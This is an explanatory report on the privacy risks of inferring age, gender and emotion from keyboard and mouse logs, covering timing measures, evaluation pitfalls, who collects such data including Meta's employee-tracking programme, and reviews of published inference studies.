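# Privacy risks of inferring age, gender and emotion from keyboard and mouse logs

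## What keyboard and mouse logs contain and what can be inferred from them

Input telemetry is a timestamped record of keyboard and mouse events that software collects passively while a person uses a device for another purpose, such as writing an email, comparing prices or filling in a form. Researchers first studied these records to confirm who was at the keyboard. Over the past fifteen years or so, they have also tried to predict a person's age, gender, stress or mood from them without reading what the person typed. Reported success ranges from barely better than guessing to above 90%, partly because studies chose their volunteers and tests differently.

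### The keyboard log

A keyboard log has one row for each event. Earl, Campbell and Buckley, in *Identifying Soft Biometric Features from a Combination of Keystroke and Mouse Dynamics*, stored the time, a code for the key, and whether the key went down or came up. If somebody types the word "the", the log might look like this:

| Time (ms) | Key | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | t | down |
| 95 | t | up |
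| 140 | h | down |
| 220 | h | up |
| 265 | e | down |
| 350 | e | up |

Dwell time is how long the typist holds one key down. Here it is 95 ms for t, 80 ms for h (220 − 140) and 85 ms for e (350 − 265). Flight time is the interval between releasing one key and pressing the next. Both flight times here are 45 ms (140 − 95 and 265 − 220). The press-to-press intervals are 140 ms and 125 ms. Flight time can be negative, because quick typists often press the next key before releasing the last. If this typist had pressed h at 80 ms, the first flight time would have been −15 ms. These values are ordinary for a practised typist. *KeyDrown* (2017), a paper on hiding keystroke timings from spying software, cites typical intervals of 125 to 215 ms between keystrokes, depending on whether the typist had practised the text.

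The names of these measures vary between studies. In *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods*, Amin and Di Iorio (2025) call dwell time "hold time", flight time "up-down time" and the press-to-press interval "down-down time". Earl and colleagues define flight time as press to press, so the two flight times in "the" are 140 and 125 ms instead of 45 ms each.

Shadman, Wahab and colleagues (2023), in *Keystroke Dynamics*, count six timings for any two successive keys. For t and h, they are the two dwell times (95 and 80 ms), press to press (140 ms), release to press (45 ms), release to release (125 ms), and first press to second release (220 ms). All six come from four clock readings, so a program that has three independent timings can calculate the other three. The number of timings grows quickly with the length of the text. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation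 in a Global Pandemic* (2020) derives 29 timings and eight key codes from "COVID-19" alone. For longer passages, researchers usually summarize the timings with averages and other statistics.

A standard desktop computer times key events with a precision of about 16 ms, according to Monaco and Tappert (2016), in *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation*. The 5 ms difference between the dwell times of h and e could therefore be measurement error, though averaging over many keystrokes reduces this error.

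### Content and timing

The log's key column records what was typed, and its time column records the timing of the typing, which is called keystroke dynamics. Browsers supply both. *UI Events* (2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), requires a browser to send a page one event when a key goes down and another when it comes up, each with attributes that identify the key. A script can discard those attributes and keep the times. Without the letters, the table above still gives dwell times of 95, 80 and 85 ms and flight times of 45 and 45 ms. The only complication is that when key presses overlap, the logger has to match each release to its press before it drops the letters.

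Route Fifty's *Signature style* (2007) describes commercial password checkers that recorded the timing of a login but not the keys. An observer may not need software on the person's machine, because some applications, such as remote login sessions and search boxes that suggest queries, send a network packet immediately after each key press. Monaco and Tappert point out that the arrival times of these packets reveal the press times. The observer would get the 140 and 125 ms intervals in the example but no dwell times.

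Deleting the letters from a log prevents an analyst from comparing how long people hold a particular key, such as e. The remaining timing data may still reveal some of the text, because the time between two keystrokes depends partly on which keys are pressed. *KeyDrown* describes a family of attacks that try to recover typed text from these intervals alone.

### The mouse log

A mouse trajectory is a sequence of timed cursor positions. Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021), in *My Mouse, My Rules*, sampled the cursor every 150 ms on a page of search results and stored its horizontal and vertical position, the time, the type of event and the page element. The first three columns below are a log of five positions at 100 ms intervals, and the other columns are calculated from them. Positions are in pixels from the top left corner of the screen.

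| Time (ms) | x | y | Distance moved (px) | Speed (px/s) | Direction below horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 100 | 130 | 140 | 50 | 500 | 53° |
| 200 | 190 | 220 | 100 | 1,000 | 53° |
| 300 | 240 | 220 | 50 | 500 | 0° |
| 400 | 260 | 220 | 20 | 200 | 0° |

The first step is 30 px across and 40 px down, so by Pythagoras the cursor travels 50 px. Dividing that distance by the time taken gives speed. Acceleration is the change in speed divided by the time between steps, which gives 5,000 px/s², then −5,000, then −3,000. The direction changes once, by 53° at the third position. The cursor travels 220 px in all, and the straight line from start to finish is 200 px, so the directness of the movement is 200/220 = 0.91. *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (Khan, Devlen and colleagues, 2023) lists these formulas and many others, including those for jerk (how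 fast the acceleration changes) and curvature. Clicks, drags and scrolling add other measures, such as the pause before a click.

These figures depend on how often the logger records the pointer's position. Without the third row, the path in the example would shrink to 206 px and the ratio would rise to 0.97, making the movement look almost straight. Browsers also reduce the number of recorded positions. W3C's *Pointer Events Working Group update* (2023) explains that they generally merge several small movements into one event when the pointer moves very fast.

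### Identity, traits and states

Analysts use these measures to answer three questions. The first is who the person is. A login check compares a new sample with the account holder's stored sample, while identification searches a pool of stored samples for the closest match. Both require a sample the person supplied earlier, and matching becomes less accurate as that sample ages. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) used data from 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords every week for eight weeks. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly rejects the right person as often as it wrongly accepts an impostor. Across four matching methods, it ranged from 14.6% to 27.2% in the week of enrolment and from 25.5% to 37.1% seven weeks later.

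Keyboard and mouse logs can also be used to infer lasting traits such as age group and gender. These are soft biometrics, traits that describe a person without identifying them uniquely. Monaco and Tappert stress that inferring them requires no earlier sample from that person, because the comparison is with other people. This exposes anyone who types on a page, not only account holders.

Logs can also be used to infer a person's temporary state, such as stress or a bad mood. Researchers often place emotions on two scales, valence (from negative to positive) and arousal (from calm to excited). A person's state changes from one session to the next, so researchers have to record the true state at the time of the log, usually with a questionnaire. An analyst with many sessions from one person can also compare that person's typing today with their typing last week, which can help infer their state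 but not their gender.

Inferences about age, gender and emotion all draw on the same few measurements, so an effect that one analyst wants to study is noise to another. Slow, hesitant movement might come from age, tiredness, anxiety or a bad mouse. The survey by Khan and colleagues cites work that attributes variation in mouse data to the brand of mouse, chair height, screen size, illness and emotional state.

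Research on inferring traits such as age and gender, and states such as emotion, from typing grew out of efforts to identify the typist. In the nineteenth century, telegraph dispatchers could recognise operators by the rhythm of their keys, and an IBM researcher, Spillane, collected keystrokes for identification in the 1970s. RAND's *Authentication by keystroke timing* (1980) gave preliminary results for computer users, and *Identity authentication based on keystroke latencies* later reported on trial use of a working identity check. Published error rates made progress look steadier than it was. Killourhy (2012), in *A Scientific Understanding of Keystroke Dynamics*, found that results often changed wildly when an evaluation was repeated, and in one case a method's error rate went from 1% to 85%. Several public collections of typing samples included the volunteers' age, gender or handedness,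 which made it easier to study what else could be inferred from typing rhythm. Earl and colleagues credit Giot and Rosenberger with the first such study, on gender.

### How attribute inference works

Attribute inference means predicting an undisclosed fact about a person from data collected for another purpose. It starts with data from people who have disclosed that fact. Leiva and colleagues paid online workers to pick a gift from a page of search results, logged their cursor activity, and then asked for their age group and gender. This produced 1,467 usable sessions, each labeled with the worker's answers.

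The analyst must next convert each log into a form that a statistical model accepts. The older method is to compute features that the analyst has chosen. Leiva and colleagues calculated 170 features, such as speeds, angles, distances and clicks, and kept 52 after discarding those that largely duplicated others. The alternative is to give a neural network the raw sequence of positions and time gaps and have it learn the patterns, which spares the analyst most of the expert work.

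Training then adjusts the model until its outputs fit the known labels. Leiva and colleagues trained on 90% of their data and tested on the remaining 10%. The trained model gives each log a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off, commonly 0.5, determines whether that score is read as "young" or "older". Anyone who has the model can apply it to the log of a stranger who answered no questionnaire.

A company that already analyses typing to check logins could skip part of this work. In modern checks, a neural network trained to tell people apart converts each typing sample into a list of numbers called an embedding. The login models studied in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* were not built to encode gender, but Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on their embeddings, using labelled samples, and predicted gender with 61% to 69% accuracy on three sets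 of keyboard and touchscreen typing.

### How to read an accuracy figure

How good 69% accuracy is depends on the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common group. In KeyRecs, one of the three typing sets, 60 of the 99 people with a recorded gender were men, so always answering "man" would be right 61% of the time. Khan and colleagues compared their best result on KeyRecs, 69.1%, with a baseline of 50%, a gain of 19 points. Against the majority-class baseline, the gain is about 8 points, assuming the test portion had the same gender mix.

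Accuracy also depends on the number of age groups. Using combined keyboard and mouse data from 240 people, Earl and colleagues assigned volunteers to one of six age groups with at best 27.6% accuracy, and to one of two with 69.2%. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time with six equal groups and 50% with two.

The F-measure takes into account the kinds of mistake a model makes. Suppose a model flags 40 of the 100 people as over 60 and is right about 20 of them. Its precision is 20/40 = 0.50, its recall is 20/30 = 0.67 (it found 20 of the 30 people over 60), and its F-measure, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.57. Its accuracy is 70%, the same as the lazy rule's, even though the lazy rule finds none of the older people. Many papers report a weighted F-measure, which averages the F-measures for each group in proportion to the group's size. The lazy rule scores 0.58 on that version,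 so a weighted F-measure, like accuracy, needs to be compared with a baseline.

AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off or on the proportion of each class in the sample. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Suppose three older people receive scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two younger people receive 0.7 and 0.3. The older person has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. The two measures can disagree. One of the gender models that Leiva and colleagues tested had a weighted F-measure of 0.523 but an AUC of 0.489, which is no better than chance.

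For ratings on a scale, such as self-reported stress, researchers often use rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If four sessions have true stress ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model ranks them 1, 3, 2 and 4, the correlation is 0.8. A high value means the order is about right, but the predicted levels may still all be far too high.

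These measures mean little if the same people appear in both the training and test data. If a researcher records twenty typing sessions from each of ten volunteers and sets aside 40 of the 200 sessions at random for testing, nearly every volunteer will have sessions in both sets. A model can then score very well on gender by recognising each volunteer's rhythm and returning the label it learned for that person, without having found anything that women's typing has in common. This is a real danger because typing is so individual.

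In a subject-disjoint test, nobody whose data trained the model appears in the test data. Parkinson and colleagues divided their volunteers into five groups of about 17, trained on three, tuned on one, tested on the last, and then rotated the groups. They also used only the training data to set the limits for trimming extreme timings. In the imaginary study, the researcher would train on eight volunteers and test on two, so the 40 test sessions would clearly be evidence about only two people.

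Leiva and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier mouse study by Yamauchi and colleagues, which randomly split several samples from each participant between training and test data. Leiva and colleagues used one trajectory per participant and tested on people whose data had not been used in training. When they rebuilt the earlier type of classifier under those conditions, it did much worse than the published results, though they suggest their task may also have been harder.

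## Who collects the logs and how much detail an inference needs

The volunteers in these studies had agreed to take part in research, but most keyboard and mouse logs are collected by websites, banks, examiners, employers, game studios and, more recently, companies that train AI agents (programs that operate a computer on a person's behalf). These logs range from records of every key press and release, which are detailed enough to calculate all the timings described earlier, to tallies of active minutes, from which none of those timings can be calculated.

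### Websites and fraud checks

Basic web analytics collect very little input data. Google Analytics counts page views and, by default, records when a visitor has scrolled 90% of the way down a page, which leaves no cursor path to analyse. Session replay is far more detailed. The site's owner adds a script that records each visit, including cursor movements and text entered in forms, so that designers can watch it later. rrweb, an open-source library behind several commercial products, stores the cursor's position every 50 ms by default. It also stores the contents of a text field each time they change. This gives the site the text and the approximate intervals between key presses, but not dwell times (how long each key is held), because rrweb doesn't record key releases. When rrweb masks a field, as it does for passwords, it replaces each character with an asterisk, which hides the text but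 not the timing.

Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan (2017), in *No Boundaries*, found session replay scripts from seven suppliers on 482 of the 50,000 most visited websites. That count is old and excludes other suppliers. Visitors who learn about the recording usually do so from a privacy policy or a cookie banner.

Login and payment pages may also run scripts to detect bots. A crude bot fills in a field within a few milliseconds and clicks a button without moving the cursor towards it, so even a rough log is enough to detect it. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives the site a score between 0 and 1 for each visitor without asking them to solve a puzzle. Google doesn't publish the full list of signals behind the score, so outsiders can't tell how finely it samples mouse movement or whether it stores which keys were pressed. The visitor sees a small badge with a link to Google's privacy policy.

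Banks' fraud checks go further and compare a customer's typing and mouse movements with that customer's earlier sessions. They can do this without knowing which letters the customer typed, as the commercial password checkers mentioned earlier did. But a bank also knows its customers' dates of birth, so it has both the timings and the ages needed to train a model to infer age.

### Exams, workplaces and games

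Online exam supervision relies mainly on the webcam and a screen recording, but some providers also check typing. In 2013, the online course company Coursera began having students type a short phrase at enrolment and again when they submitted work, so that it could compare the rhythms. This kind of check needs press and release times for known keys. Students know about it because they have to supply the first sample, but that doesn't tell them what else the provider could calculate from their typing.

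Workplace monitoring logs range from coarse activity summaries to full text. Hubstaff, a time-tracking product, reports the share of seconds in each ten-minute block in which employees use the keyboard or mouse, but doesn't record which keys they press. Nobody could recover a dwell time from that percentage. Teramind, a rival product, can log the typed text itself. Thousands of employers use technology to track workers' location, productivity or communications, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), though that figure covers all monitoring, not only input logs. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told ABC News that many employers are open about their tools, while others score and rank staff without telling them. The article also cites a university investigation that found some of the most common monitoring programs had passed workers'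 names and email addresses to hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it.

Games produce the densest logs. For *BEACON*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people playing the shooting game Valorant for about 102.5 hours, with their written consent. The logger stored each key press and release, each mouse movement and click, and the player's mouse settings. It collected about 90 million mouse events, or 244 per second of play, compared with 1.4 keyboard events per second. The full keyboard record took up only 41 MB, so storage costs are unlikely to deter anyone from keeping such data.

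This was a research program, not a game company's own telemetry. The public datasets of ordinary play that Singh and colleagues list are much larger and much less detailed. Two of them, from Counter-Strike and StarCraft II, cover millions of players but contain match statistics such as actions per minute instead of individual key events. A game has to read every input to work, so a studio could log more than this. Whether it does usually depends on its privacy policy.

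### Recordings for training AI agents

Developers of AI agents want examples of people using ordinary software. A recording typically pairs each action with its context, such as the application, the button clicked and a screenshot. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that one dataset may store a single "click" where another stores the press and the release separately, and that datasets differ in how often they log pointing and scrolling. Only separate press and release events show how long someone held the button down.

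Much of the fine timing may disappear before anyone trains a model. AgentNet, a public collection of more than 22,000 recorded tasks released in 2025, merges successive key presses into strings of text and reduces mouse movements to their start and end points. Training an agent requires a record that the person typed "invoice" and clicked Save, but not how many milliseconds they held the v. The raw recording may still contain that detail, so the privacy risk depends partly on who keeps it and for how long. People who record tasks for such a dataset generally know they are doing so. In 2026, Meta tried a different arrangement, recording employees during their normal work.

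### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

On 21 April 2026, Meta told its US staff in an internal memo that it was installing software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. The tool would run on a list of work-related apps and websites and take occasional snapshots of the screen, Paul and Horwitz (2026) reported. Meta wanted to improve its models at tasks they still did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesman said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess staff performance. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff they couldn't opt out on a work laptop, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*.

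The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), collected more than the announcement suggested. By late May it covered over 200 apps and websites. Paul and Sterling reported that Meta had told staff in a question-and-answer document that the tool would capture emails and direct messages sent to US employees, wherever the sender was. One employee analysed the log files with Anthropic's AI model Claude and found that they stored, unencrypted, web addresses, code changes, clipboard contents and the times when the computer slept and woke. Colleagues replicated the analysis. Meta called the employee's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address the specific claims.

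Meta also said that it "dissociated" the data from information identifying the employee, and therefore couldn't look up or delete one person's records. Turner reported in *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in May that no humans were reviewing the data, that the company stripped out content as far as possible, and that it wasn't using anything for surveillance or performance tracking. These assurances are hard to reconcile with a tool that captured emails. An email normally names its sender and recipient, so removing an employee number from the record wouldn't make it anonymous.

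More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the programme by June, and more than 1,800 eventually did. They worried about passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. heise's *After protests* reports that some kept ignoring the consent request and others found device settings that disabled the tool. In June, Meta offered a button that paused the recording for 30 minutes. Staff who handled sensitive material, or who had trouble with bandwidth or battery charging, could apply for an exemption. Meta also said that it would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

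That last assurance soon failed. On 18 June, Meta discovered that the collected data was open to the whole company. Engineers issued a patch within four hours, but it didn't work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026). On 22 June, an engineer circulated a security notice. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the notice covered 45,000 database tables, including private conversations and performance data. Meta paused the programme the same day and said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. Bosworth conceded that the implementation had not met the standards in the company's privacy review.

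Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that MCI was still suspended in mid-September 2026. Meta hadn't cancelled it, and indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company hasn't explained how it used the data or whether it trained any model on them.

No published account reports that Meta inferred anyone's age, gender or emotion from these records. An employer would have little reason to infer age or gender, which are usually in its personnel files already, but stress or mood would be new information. The closest allegation comes from 26 employees, who claim in a lawsuit that Meta used keystroke monitoring in choosing whom to lay off (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). Press accounts also omit how often the tool sampled the cursor and whether it kept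 the time of each key release, which would show what an analyst could have done with the logs.

### Clock resolution and sampling rate

A clock's resolution is the smallest time difference it can register. Suppose a clock ticks every 15 ms, much like the desktop clocks described earlier, and each event is logged at the time of the latest tick. A typist holds a key for 95 ms. If the press coincides with a tick, the logged dwell time is 90 ms. If the press comes 14 ms after a tick, the logged dwell time is 105 ms. This rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 6 ms (15/√6) to each dwell time. Averaging over 100 key presses reduces the error to about 0.6 ms, as long as the presses fall at random points between ticks.

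In *The Effect of Clock Resolution on Keystroke Dynamics*, Killourhy and Maxion (2008) measured how much clock resolution matters in practice. They had 51 people type the same password 400 times each and timed the keys with a clock accurate to about 0.2 ms. They then calculated the times that coarser clocks would have recorded for the same key presses. With typical computer clocks, the equal error rate of the login checks rose by only about 4.2%, though none of the checks was good enough for practical use even with the better clock. The study covered identity checks with a single password, so it is indirect evidence about inferring age or stress. But models of those traits mostly use averages over many keystrokes, and browsers now commonly supply times to a millisecond or better, so ordinary clocks are unlikely to be the main limit on these inferences.

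The sampling rate matters more for the mouse. The table shows how many positions three of the recorders described so far would store during a quick 300 ms movement.

| Recorder | Time between positions | Positions stored in 300 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Leiva and colleagues' search page | 150 ms | 3 |
| rrweb, default setting | 50 ms | 7 |
| Singh and colleagues' game logger | about 4 ms on average | about 70 |

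Calculating speed takes two positions, acceleration three, and jerk four. The slowest recorder would therefore yield only one acceleration for this movement and no jerk. It would also miss any small correction the hand makes just before a click, so an analyst who believes such corrections differ with age needs the faster logs.

### How many events an inference needs

More events help up to a point, and that point comes sooner for traits than for moods. An invented example shows why. Suppose younger people hold keys down for 97.5 ms on average and older people for 102.5 ms. Within each group, people's own averages vary with a standard deviation of 15 ms, and one person's successive key presses vary with a standard deviation of 25 ms. An analyst with equal numbers from each group averages *n* dwell times per person and labels anyone above 100 ms "older". If the variation follows the usual bell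 curve, the expected accuracy is

Φ(2.5 / √(15² + 25²/*n*)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. One keystroke gives 53% accuracy and 25 keystrokes give 56%. An unlimited number gives 57%. After the first 25, which a typist at 40 words a minute produces in under eight seconds, the analyst already knows this person's average well enough. The remaining errors arise because many young people really do type like older ones. To do better, the analyst has to measure other things, such as flight times or pauses.

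Mood is different because the analyst can compare people with themselves. If stress lengthens a typist's dwell times by 5 ms and the analyst already knows that typist's calm average, the 15 ms of variation between people drops out of the formula. Accuracy is then 69% with 25 keystrokes and 84% with 100, and it keeps rising with more. These figures are optimistic, because tiredness or a different chair could also shift the average by 5 ms from one day to the next. Still, an employer with months of logs is better placed to infer stress than a website with one visit, because the employer can estimate each typist's calm average.

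Age and gender models can therefore work with brief samples, such as the short cursor trajectories in Leiva and colleagues' search task.

### Device information

The same hand movement produces different logs on different equipment. If each count moves the cursor one pixel, moving a mouse 2 cm shifts the cursor about 315 px at a sensitivity of 400 counts per inch and about 630 px at 800, so the same movement appears twice as fast at the higher setting. An analyst who knows the setting can correct for it. Otherwise, ratios such as directness are safer measures because they don't change when every distance doubles. Singh and colleagues saved each player's sensitivity settings, computer details and display details, and recorded most players in a laboratory to keep the hardware consistent.

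Differences in equipment can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. If the older volunteers in a study mostly use office desktops and the younger ones use laptops, a model can separate the age groups by recognising their keyboards. It would pass even a subject-disjoint test, because the new volunteers would use the same kinds of machine, but it would fail in an office where everyone has the same laptop.

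### Where the labels come from

Account profiles are the easiest source of training labels. A shop that has dates of birth for a tenth of its customers can train a model on those customers and apply it to the rest, including visitors without an account. Employers and universities have such details for nearly all their staff and students. A company that lacks them may be able to buy them, because email addresses like those that monitoring programs passed to brokers make it easy to match records between databases.

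Profiles contain mistakes and lies. If a test sorts people into two age groups and their profiles put a random tenth of them in the wrong group, a model that was always right would appear to be 90% accurate. Customers who fill in their date of birth may also differ from those who leave it blank.

Surveys cost more than account profiles but let the analyst choose the question. Emotion models usually depend on surveys because account profiles don't record how people felt at a given moment. Some researchers also take physical measurements. AMuCS, a public dataset that Singh and colleagues list, combines keyboard and mouse records from 256 Counter-Strike players with eye tracking and physiological signals.

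Analysts can use public datasets instead of recruiting participants. Singh and colleagues list more than 20, though most have between 10 and 120 participants, and researchers collected most of them for login checks. An analyst can use one for attribute inference only if it includes the participants' age, gender or mood.

### When a model carries over

A model trained on a public dataset, or on data from another company's customers, can work on new logs only if the measurements match. A model trained on press and release times can't be applied to a log that contains only presses. One trained on cursor positions recorded every 4 ms will misinterpret positions recorded every 150 ms, because the missing detail makes every path look straighter. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues had to translate each of their datasets into a common set of actions and merge consecutive pointing events before they could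 compare the datasets.

New hardware can make the predictions less accurate even when the log formats match. In the invented example, if the analyst moved the age model to an office where the keyboards add 20 ms to every dwell time, and had plenty of keystrokes per person, the model would label 88% of the younger staff "older", because the cut-off is still 100 ms. The AUC wouldn't change, since everyone's score shifts by the same amount and the order stays the same, so a model can have a high AUC on a new device and still make very poor predictions. Such a collapse in accuracy may be easy to fix. Here the analyst could move the cut-off to 120 ms, without any new labels if the mix of ages was similar.

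A change of task is harder to correct for. In Valorant, players mainly press the W, A, S and D keys, which move the character. How long someone holds W (its dwell time) depends on how far they want to walk, so a model trained on dwell times from emails would be measuring something else. Touchscreens lack most of the evidence a mouse provides, because they don't record how a finger moves between taps.

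People also use the same software in different ways. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that blind and sighted users largely used the same methods to complete a task but differed sharply in their low-level input. For example, a screen reader user may press Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user would point to with the mouse. A model trained only on sighted people would have almost no cursor movement to analyze for this user, and might misclassify steady tabbing as slowness or hesitation. The log would also show fairly plainly that the person uses a screen reader, a more sensitive fact than the one the model was built to predict.

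## Inferring age and gender from typing

Published accuracies for predicting gender from typing range from about 60% to 98%, and accuracies for age also vary widely. Most of the highest figures come from small groups of volunteers and from tests that may have included the same people in the training and test data. Accuracy is usually lower for people who weren't in the training data, though several results are still clearly better than guessing, especially when the age groups are far apart.

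### Why typing might reflect age or gender

People tend to type more slowly as they age. In *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability* (2025), a study of 177 adults in South Korea, people under 40 took about 0.2 seconds from one key press to the next on their phones. People over 40 took longer and held each key down longer. Discover Magazine's *Young People on Cellphones Are Catching Up* describes a phone typing test with 37,370 participants, in which those aged 10 to 19 averaged 39.6 words a minute and those in their fifties averaged 26.3.

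Slower movement may not explain all of that gap. The article suggests that typing style also contributed, since some people type with their thumbs and others with an index finger. Thumb typing is probably a habit of people who had phones when they were young, and they may well keep it at 55. Neither study can separate the effects of ageing from such habits, because each compared people of different ages over a short period instead of following the same people for decades. A model that infers age from index-finger typing will become less accurate as today's thumb typists grow older, but one that relies on slower movement should keep working.

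Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, analysed an online typing test that 168,960 volunteers took on desktop keyboards. On average, typists pressed a quarter of keys before releasing the previous one. The fastest tenth did this for half of their key presses, and the slowest tenth for 8%. Mechanical typewriters didn't allow it, so people who learned on one could only have picked up the habit later.

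Training and occupation could also produce differences that look like effects of age or sex. Schools and employers once taught typing mainly to women who were going to be secretaries, so older women may type differently from older men because of that training. The effect of training seems to be small. Dhakal and colleagues found that trained typists averaged 54 words a minute and untrained ones 49, a gap of 0.27 standard deviations. In a group with equal numbers of each, an analyst using speed alone to guess whether someone was trained would be right about 55% of the time. The volunteers were mostly young people who wanted to test their typing, so the gap may be larger among people who learned in the typewriter era.

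Typing may reveal a person's field of study more clearly. In *On the Inference of Soft Biometrics from Typing Patterns*, Udandarao, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) predicted whether people studied computer science with up to 85% accuracy from desktop typing. Always guessing "computer science" would have been right about 57% of the time. If a larger share of men than women in a sample are programmers, a model that predicts gender may partly be detecting programming experience.

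Hand size is the most direct physical explanation for a gender difference in typing, because men's hands are larger on average and can reach distant keys with less movement. The evidence for it is weak. Udandarao and colleagues also predicted height, which goes with hand size, and their best model was off by 2.65 inches on average. Predicting the average height for everyone would have been off by about 3.2 inches, if heights in the sample followed a bell curve. That modest improvement might come from predicting gender rather than hand size, since the men were presumably taller.

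### From 387 log files to an age group

*User attribution through keystroke dynamics-based author age estimation*, by Tsimperidis, Rostami and colleagues, describes in unusual detail how to build an age model. They wanted to help investigators profile an unknown attacker. Their 118 volunteers ran a keylogger on their computers during everyday use, in any program, and could switch it off. This produced 387 log files, each with 2,800 to 4,500 key presses and releases, or very roughly 1,400 to 2,250 keystrokes.

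The paper includes a few lines from one log, in which the volunteer typed N, A and I with dwell times of 148, 240 and 155 ms and press-to-press intervals of 282 and 226 ms.

Tsimperidis and colleagues then turned each file into a row of features, using the dwell time of every key and the press-to-press interval of every ordered pair of keys. A keyboard with 104 keys has 104 dwell times and 104² = 10,816 pairs, which makes 10,920 possible features for only 387 files. Most of those pairs rarely occur in ordinary typing, so the researchers needed a way to choose which features to use.

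They used information gain, which measures how much less uncertain the age group becomes once the value of a feature is known. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a set of files is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of files in age group *i*. It is zero if all the files belong to one group and highest if the groups are equal in size. The analyst then divides the *N* files into bins by the value of the feature, such as short and long dwell times, and works out the entropy of each bin. With nⱼ files in bin *j*, the information gain is

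IG = H − Σ (nⱼ/N) Hⱼ.

Suppose there are 100 files, half from younger and half from older people, so the entropy H is ln 2 = 0.693. Sixty files have a short dwell time for the E key, and 40 of those come from younger people. The other 40 files have a long dwell time, and 10 of those come from younger people. The entropies of the two groups are 0.637 and 0.562, and their weighted average is 0.607, so the information gain is 0.693 − 0.607 = 0.086. A feature unrelated to age would leave both groups half young and half old, so its gain would be zero.

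In the real data, more than 90% of the features had no information gain. The best feature was the dwell time of E, at 0.146. The four age groups had an entropy of about 1.32, so this feature removed about 11% of the uncertainty about age group. Twelve of the top 15 features were dwell times, and only three were intervals between two keys. This may be because an interval includes any pause to think about what to write, whereas people rarely stop to think while holding a key down.

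Tsimperidis and colleagues then tried five kinds of classifier with between 100 and 700 of the top features. The best was a radial basis function network, which put 89.7% of files in the right age group when it used 400 features. This kind of network clusters similar training files, measures how close a new file is to the centre of each cluster, and converts those distances into a score for each age group. The groups were 18–25 (96 files), 26–35 (129), 36–45 (117) and 46 or over (45), so always answering "26–35" would have been right 33.3% of the time.

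That is a large gain over the baseline, but the test split the data by file, not by person. The average volunteer supplied more than three files, so nearly every test file probably had others by the same person in the training data. The other four classifiers scored only 68% to 76%. The winning network used 120 clusters for files from 118 people, enough to give almost every volunteer their own cluster. It may have scored higher because it was better at recognising individuals, although the paper doesn't test this. The paper also describes ranking the features before splitting the files. If so, age labels from the test files helped to choose the features.

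In *Age and gender as cyber attribution features* (2021), Tsimperidis, Yucel and Katos later classified the same 387 files by both gender and age, so their results can't show whether the method works on other people.

### The studies behind the high scores

Giot and Rosenberger wanted to improve login checks by adding an estimate of the user's gender. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier based on the boundary that best separates two groups, on keystroke timings from a fixed phrase, and reported 91% accuracy. Fairhurst and Da Costa-Abreu had published a similar study in 2011, aimed at people who lie about their gender on social networks. Idrus and colleagues extended the approach to age, handedness and whether people typed with one hand or two. Sanon describes their data in *Keystroke dynamics and fairness* as five passwords with ten attempts at each.

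Other researchers moved on to free text. Plank (2018), in *Predicting Authorship and Author Traits from Keystroke Dynamics*, compared what people wrote with how they typed it. Li and colleagues and Buker and colleagues predicted gender from online chats. The figures in the table below come from Udandarao and colleagues' comparison of these and other studies.

| Study | People | Text | Trait | Test | Reported score |
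|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairhurst and Da Costa-Abreu (2011) | 133 | Fixed | Gender | k-fold | 97.5% |
| Giot and Rosenberger (2012) | 133 | Fixed | Gender | k-fold | 91.6% |
| Idrus and colleagues (2014) | 110 | Both | Gender | Held out | 86% |
| Idrus and colleagues (2014) | 110 | Both | Under 30, or 30 and over | Held out | 78% |
| Plank (2018) | 144 | Free | Gender | k-fold | 73.3% |
| Plank (2018) | 144 | Free | Age | k-fold | 63.5% |
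| Li and colleagues (2019) | 45 | Free | Gender | k-fold | 72% |
| Buker and colleagues (2019) | 60 | Free | Gender | k-fold | 98.3% |

In a k-fold test, each of *k* parts of the data serves as the test data in turn. A test described as "k-fold" or "held out" may still have samples from the same person in both the training and test data, which can greatly affect the results. Udandarao and colleagues got "near-perfect results" from an ordinary k-fold test on their own 117 volunteers, but left them out of their main findings as unrealistic.

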